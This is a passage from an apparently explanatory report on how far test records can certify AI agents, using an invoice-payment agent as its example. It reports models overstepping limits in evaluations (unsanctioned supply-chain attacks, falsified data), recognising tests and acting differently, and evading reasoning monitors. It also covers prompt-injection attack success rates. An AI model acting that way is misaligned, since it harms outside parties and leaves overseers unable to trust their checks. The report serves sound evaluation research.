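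- The *operational layer* checks whether the current situation is one in which the robot has permission to act. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The *functional layer* controls the action itself. It limits the force of the robot's arm as it hands over the water.

If the three layers work with probabilities of 99, 98 and 97 percent, the whole system is safe with a probability of at least 94 percent, by the same sum as before. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies the probability that the first layer works by the probability that the second works given that the first does, and then by the probability that the third works given that the first two do.

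Another of their formulas is wrong. It is meant to improve on the simple sum by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10 percent of runs and otherwise all work, so the system is safe 90 percent of the time. The simple sum gives a lower limit of 70 percent, but their formula adds 10 points for each of the three pairs and gives 100 percent. A valid version can add back only two of the three pairs, which gives 90 percent here. Joint failures are a realistic concern because several layers may rely on the same language model.

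The claim that agents need three layers rests on when information becomes available. The user's instructions come first, the state of the world later, and the effects of an action only while it happens, so no check at a single moment can cover all three. This is a good argument for repeated checks, but it doesn't require three separate programs, because a single monitor that examines every call and reply also receives the information as it arrives. Bensalem and colleagues would answer that such a monitor contains the three stages, in which case their claim is about the timing of checks.

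The functional layer also transfers poorly to software. Its main tools are control barrier functions and simulations, which need the dynamics model that the invoice agent lacks. The agent also alternates between observing and acting, so the operational layer's check that conditions still match those under which the system was certified has to be repeated before every payment.

The proposal gives only illustrative probabilities and reports no experiment. Bensalem and colleagues describe several obstacles to estimating the real probabilities. The steps of a run depend on each other, so standard statistical bounds don't apply directly. The estimates also have to be redone whenever the company replaces its language model.

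One proposal for handling gradual change is to use contracts that weaken in proportion to how far an assumption is from the truth. This could work for a water tank, where a drain that is slightly slower than expected reduces the safety margin a little. Its proponents acknowledge that the approach requires a way to measure the distance between behaviours, which nobody has yet worked out for the meanings language models handle. There is also no useful measure of distance between account numbers, so the agent has to stop when an assumption about them fails.

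## Can a clean test record count as a certificate?

A company can test its invoice agent without modelling the bank or writing tool contracts. Suppose the agent makes 3,000 trial payments and gets every one right. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, agrees that such records prove less than developers imply, but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. A short calculation shows which claims a clean record supports.

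### The zero-failure bound

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of p that leaves only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Average failures this allows in 100,000 tasks |
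|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.0% | 1,977 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 574 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The company would need about three million clean runs to show that the agent fails at most once in a million payments. Collecting that many runs from real payments would take 250 years at 1,000 invoices a month.

The confidence level describes the method, not this particular agent. An agent whose failure rate is above the limit has less than a 5 percent chance of a clean record. The probability that this agent is below the limit also depends on what the company knew beforehand. Kaur therefore calculates how far a clean record should shift the odds between two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, 520 clean runs are strong evidence and shift the odds almost 14-fold towards the safer hypothesis. If the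 rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, the same record is weak evidence and shifts the odds only 1.3-fold.

A failure does not rule out certification. With one failure, the company needs about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 0.1 percent. But it has to fix the number of runs in advance, because even an unreliable agent will eventually produce a long streak without failures.

Sequential tests avoid this problem by weighing the evidence after every run. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses one that compares an acceptable failure rate with an unacceptable one. When these rates are 0.1 and 1 percent, the paper's formula implies that an agent failing 0.39 percent of the time will eventually pass if testers can continue without limit. Passing is therefore evidence against a rate of 1 percent, but it does not show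 that the rate is as low as 0.1 percent.

The choice of formula also matters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for statistical certificates that regulators could use, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is more general but very conservative. After 3,000 clean runs, it still allows a failure rate of up to 2.2 percent.

All these limits assume that the tests are a random sample of real tasks, the runs are independent, and the company deploys the same agent it tested.

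### When real tasks differ from the tests

Suppose the agent mishandles half of the invoices from suppliers that have just changed banks, and makes no other mistakes. If one test invoice in 1,000 comes from such a supplier, the failure rate is 0.05 percent, and the agent has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a mistake. Then a local bank closes, and for a month one real invoice in 20 has new account details. The failure rate rises to 2.5 percent, 25 times the limit calculated from the tests.

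The company can allow for such changes if it knows how large they can be. If no kind of task is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the original limit. In this example c is 50, so the limit becomes 5 percent. Kaur points out that without such an assumption, a clean test record places no limit on failures in use.

Kaur also compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks.

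Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than thousands of extra runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.015 percent on its falsification rate with that explanation. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent, more than ten times that limit.

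Two tests of the same kind of behaviour can rank models in opposite orders. In one OpenAI test, a model gets a very difficult hacking exercise with a tempting target planted outside the authorised area. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, this result covers only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary.

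The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then simulated a hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

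### Runs that fail together

Testers often create thousands of cases by varying a smaller number of templates. If the agent handles one version of an invoice correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so each extra version adds little information. A standard correction is

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of versions per template and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With 25 versions of each template and ρ = 0.1, the company's 3,000 runs are worth about 882, and the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.34 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a model of the correlation for formal reports.

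Counting prompts instead of responses can also hide the failure rate. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. The result therefore shows how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

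Failures can cluster in use as well. If a bank changes the format of its replies, every agent that misreads the new format may fail on the same day. An average of 100 failures per 100,000 tasks could then come from thousands of failures in one month and none in most others.

### When the agent changes

A new model, prompt or safety setting can invalidate a test record. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when its separate safety classifiers were switched off. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test. The first result would have been much too pessimistic about the updated variant. Similarly, an old clean record would greatly overstate a model's safety if an update made it refuse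 far less often.

After an update, the company has to start counting again or show that the change cannot affect the result. Certificates that don't depend on the agent, such as Baheri and Wei's risk ceiling, avoid this.

### Attackers who choose the inputs

Fraudsters look for invoices that work rather than sending a random sample, and they can try again. In OpenAI's internal tests with malicious instructions hidden in outside content, Astra resisted an average of 99.79 percent of attacks. If each new attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

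The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent is still far higher than a company would want for payments.

A skilled attack that fails can be better evidence than a large benchmark. Kaur considers a testing campaign that would break an unsafe agent 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the agent is acceptable rise ninefold. On a fixed benchmark, the agent would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure to produce the same shift, if an unsafe agent failed on 0.1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 percent.

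This calculation counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. Testers also need to know how often the campaign succeeds against an agent known to be unsafe. Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate.

### Models that recognise tests

Some language models write in their reasoning that a task is probably a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. Later measurements vary widely:

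| Tester | Model | Runs in which the model stated that it might be in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5, early checkpoint | 43% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated office coding | 2.8% |
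| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, simulated office coding | 9.6% |

The first two figures come from Forkast, and the rest from the GPT-6 Astra system card. The two results for GPT-5.5 differ by 15 percentage points, so comparisons between separate rounds of tests are unreliable.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists among the card's main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects later models to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course.

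If the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, only runs without that suspicion provide evidence about real use. If it recognises 50.6 percent of 3,000 clean runs as tests, 1,482 runs remain and the zero-failure bound doubles to 0.2 percent. This bound still assumes that the remaining tasks are typical of real work.

It also assumes that the agent always states its suspicion. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's system card, which reports that this model can often tell tests from real use without saying so. If an agent silently recognised every test, 3,000 clean runs would put no upper limit on its failure rate in work it believes is real.

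A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercise, Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it believed no real system was at risk, the test exaggerated the danger. AISI is investigating whether that is why it attacked. Apollo Research found low rates of misbehaviour but concluded that they were not substantial evidence either way, because recognition rates were high and the testing period was short.

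One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra produce that turn again while another language model simulated the tools. A judge model compared each result with the original and picked the simulated version as real 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

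OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's advantage was about the same when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test. The monitor found no cases in its highest category, behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. The zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 0.0055 percent for the rate of such behaviour, or one turn in 18,000. This limit applies only to single turns in OpenAI's own office and to behaviour that the monitor would have detected.

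### Searching for rare failures

Plain sampling is an expensive way to measure rare failures. *SCARCE* (2026) calculates that if failures occur once in 100,000 runs, testers need about ten million runs to estimate the rate to within roughly 10 percent. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and giving each of them less weight. If P(x) is the probability of case x in real use and Q(x) its probability in the tests, the estimated failure rate is

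p̂ = (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all failed runs.

Suppose one real invoice in 10,000 comes from a supplier that has just changed banks. The company runs 1,000 tests and uses such invoices in half of them, so each of those tests has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000. If ten of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 10 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or two in a million. At that rate, plain sampling would produce one failure in 500,000 runs on average.

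The result's reliability depends on the choice of dangerous cases. The other 500 test invoices produced no failures, but by the zero-failure bound, up to 0.6 percent of ordinary invoices could still fail. The company therefore has a precise estimate of the danger it knew about but little information about any others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. If the tests rarely include a kind of failure that matters in real use, the few examples that appear get very large weights, which makes the estimate unstable. If none appear, the estimate is too low.

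*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) makes the search more dependable by shifting the tests step by step towards cases that have failed, while keeping some ordinary cases among them. If a tenth of the tests always come from the ordinary mix, no case can have a weight above ten. The company still has to know P, the mix of invoices in real use, and a fraudster can change that mix.

### Conformal prediction

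Conformal prediction sets a margin around a new prediction by ranking past errors. Suppose a model predicts the company's bank balance after each payment, and the company has the errors of 99 past predictions. If the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 100 errors, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. If the 95th-smallest of the 99 known errors is €12, a margin of €12 on either side of the prediction will contain the true balance with 95 percent probability.

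*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the general statement. For n past cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the prediction set C satisfies

1 − α ≤ Pr(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

X is the input and Y is the true answer. In the example, the probability lies between 95 and 96 percent. Neither limit requires a model of the bank, but both require the data to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of the past and new cases is equally likely. If the bank introduces a new fee, the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the next one. The upper limit also requires that no two errors are equal.

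The guarantee also holds only on average. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that good results on easy cases can hide poor ones on hard cases. If 90 percent of payments are routine and the margin covers all of them, it can miss half of the rest and still reach 95 percent coverage overall.

Agents act over many steps, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that a guarantee for each step does not carry over to the whole task. The risks of the steps add up, as they do for a learned world model. Keeping the total risk below 5 percent over 20 steps, without assuming the steps are independent, requires 99.75 percent coverage at each step, which takes at least 399 past errors.

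*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies a related method, *conformal risk control*, to tool calls. Suppose a guard gives each call a risk score and blocks calls above a threshold. The company labels 999 past calls as harmful or harmless and chooses the highest threshold that would have let through at most nine harmful calls. If the next call is exchangeable with these, the chance that it is harmful and gets through is at most (9 + 1) / 1,000, or 1 percent.

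Agents that read each other's output can break this condition even when nothing in the outside world changes. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) set the margin using answers a model gave alone, then let the model read other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90 to 74 percent. On questions where the model had low confidence, coverage fell from 87 to 47 percent, while the average a monitor would see was still 76 percent. An attacker who controls the other agents could cause this drop deliberately.

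Online versions adjust the margin as new results arrive. According to *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025), some have guarantees even when an adversary chooses the data. Those guarantees apply to the average over a long run, so one early miss could still send €50,000 to a fraudster.

### Trials and monitoring in medicine and aviation

Defenders of test records can reply that other industries also rely on trials. Kaur recalls that in early drug approvals, the absence of side effects in small trials counted as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but required larger ones, planned in advance, and limited each claim to what the trial could support. A trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect is still consistent with a true rate of 0.1 percent, so regulators continue to collect reports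 after approval.

Aviation supports a weaker version of the argument. Official guidance for airliners puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for some 342,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate this rate, so in addition to test flights, manufacturers analyse the design, duplicate critical parts and learn from aircraft in service.

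Monitoring after release is especially valuable for AI agents because the tasks are real. The company doesn't have to imitate the mix of invoices, and if the agent suspects it is being tested, it is wrong. The company could have a colleague check each of the first 3,000 real payments before the money leaves. If the colleague catches every mistake, the company gets a failure rate from real use without losing money.

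If an automatic monitor detects only a share d of failures, n runs without an alarm put an upper limit of about 3/(nd) on the failure rate. The limit is therefore twice as high for a monitor that detects half of failures as for one that detects them all. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, but it found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Mowshowitz notes that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The comparison with medicine is weakest here because drugs do not evade doctors' checks for side effects.

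### What official guidance asks for

US guidance on testing agents is still at an early stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents in a Federal Register notice (2026). It requested examples and recommendations but set no requirements. In February NIST started an initiative to develop technical standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). A March overview from NIST (2026) lists tests of how well leading models resist new attacks aimed at agents.

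Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, says in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that part of the delay arose because standards bodies had barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems when agents arrived. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of systems it classes as high-risk to test against probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance, and to monitor the systems after release. It does not prescribe a failure rate or a number of runs.

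Kaur proposes a reporting template that would let readers calculate the limits themselves. Developers would state, among other things, what counts as one trial, how many trials they ran, how many failed, how strongly the results were correlated, and how the tests differ from real use. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between runs.
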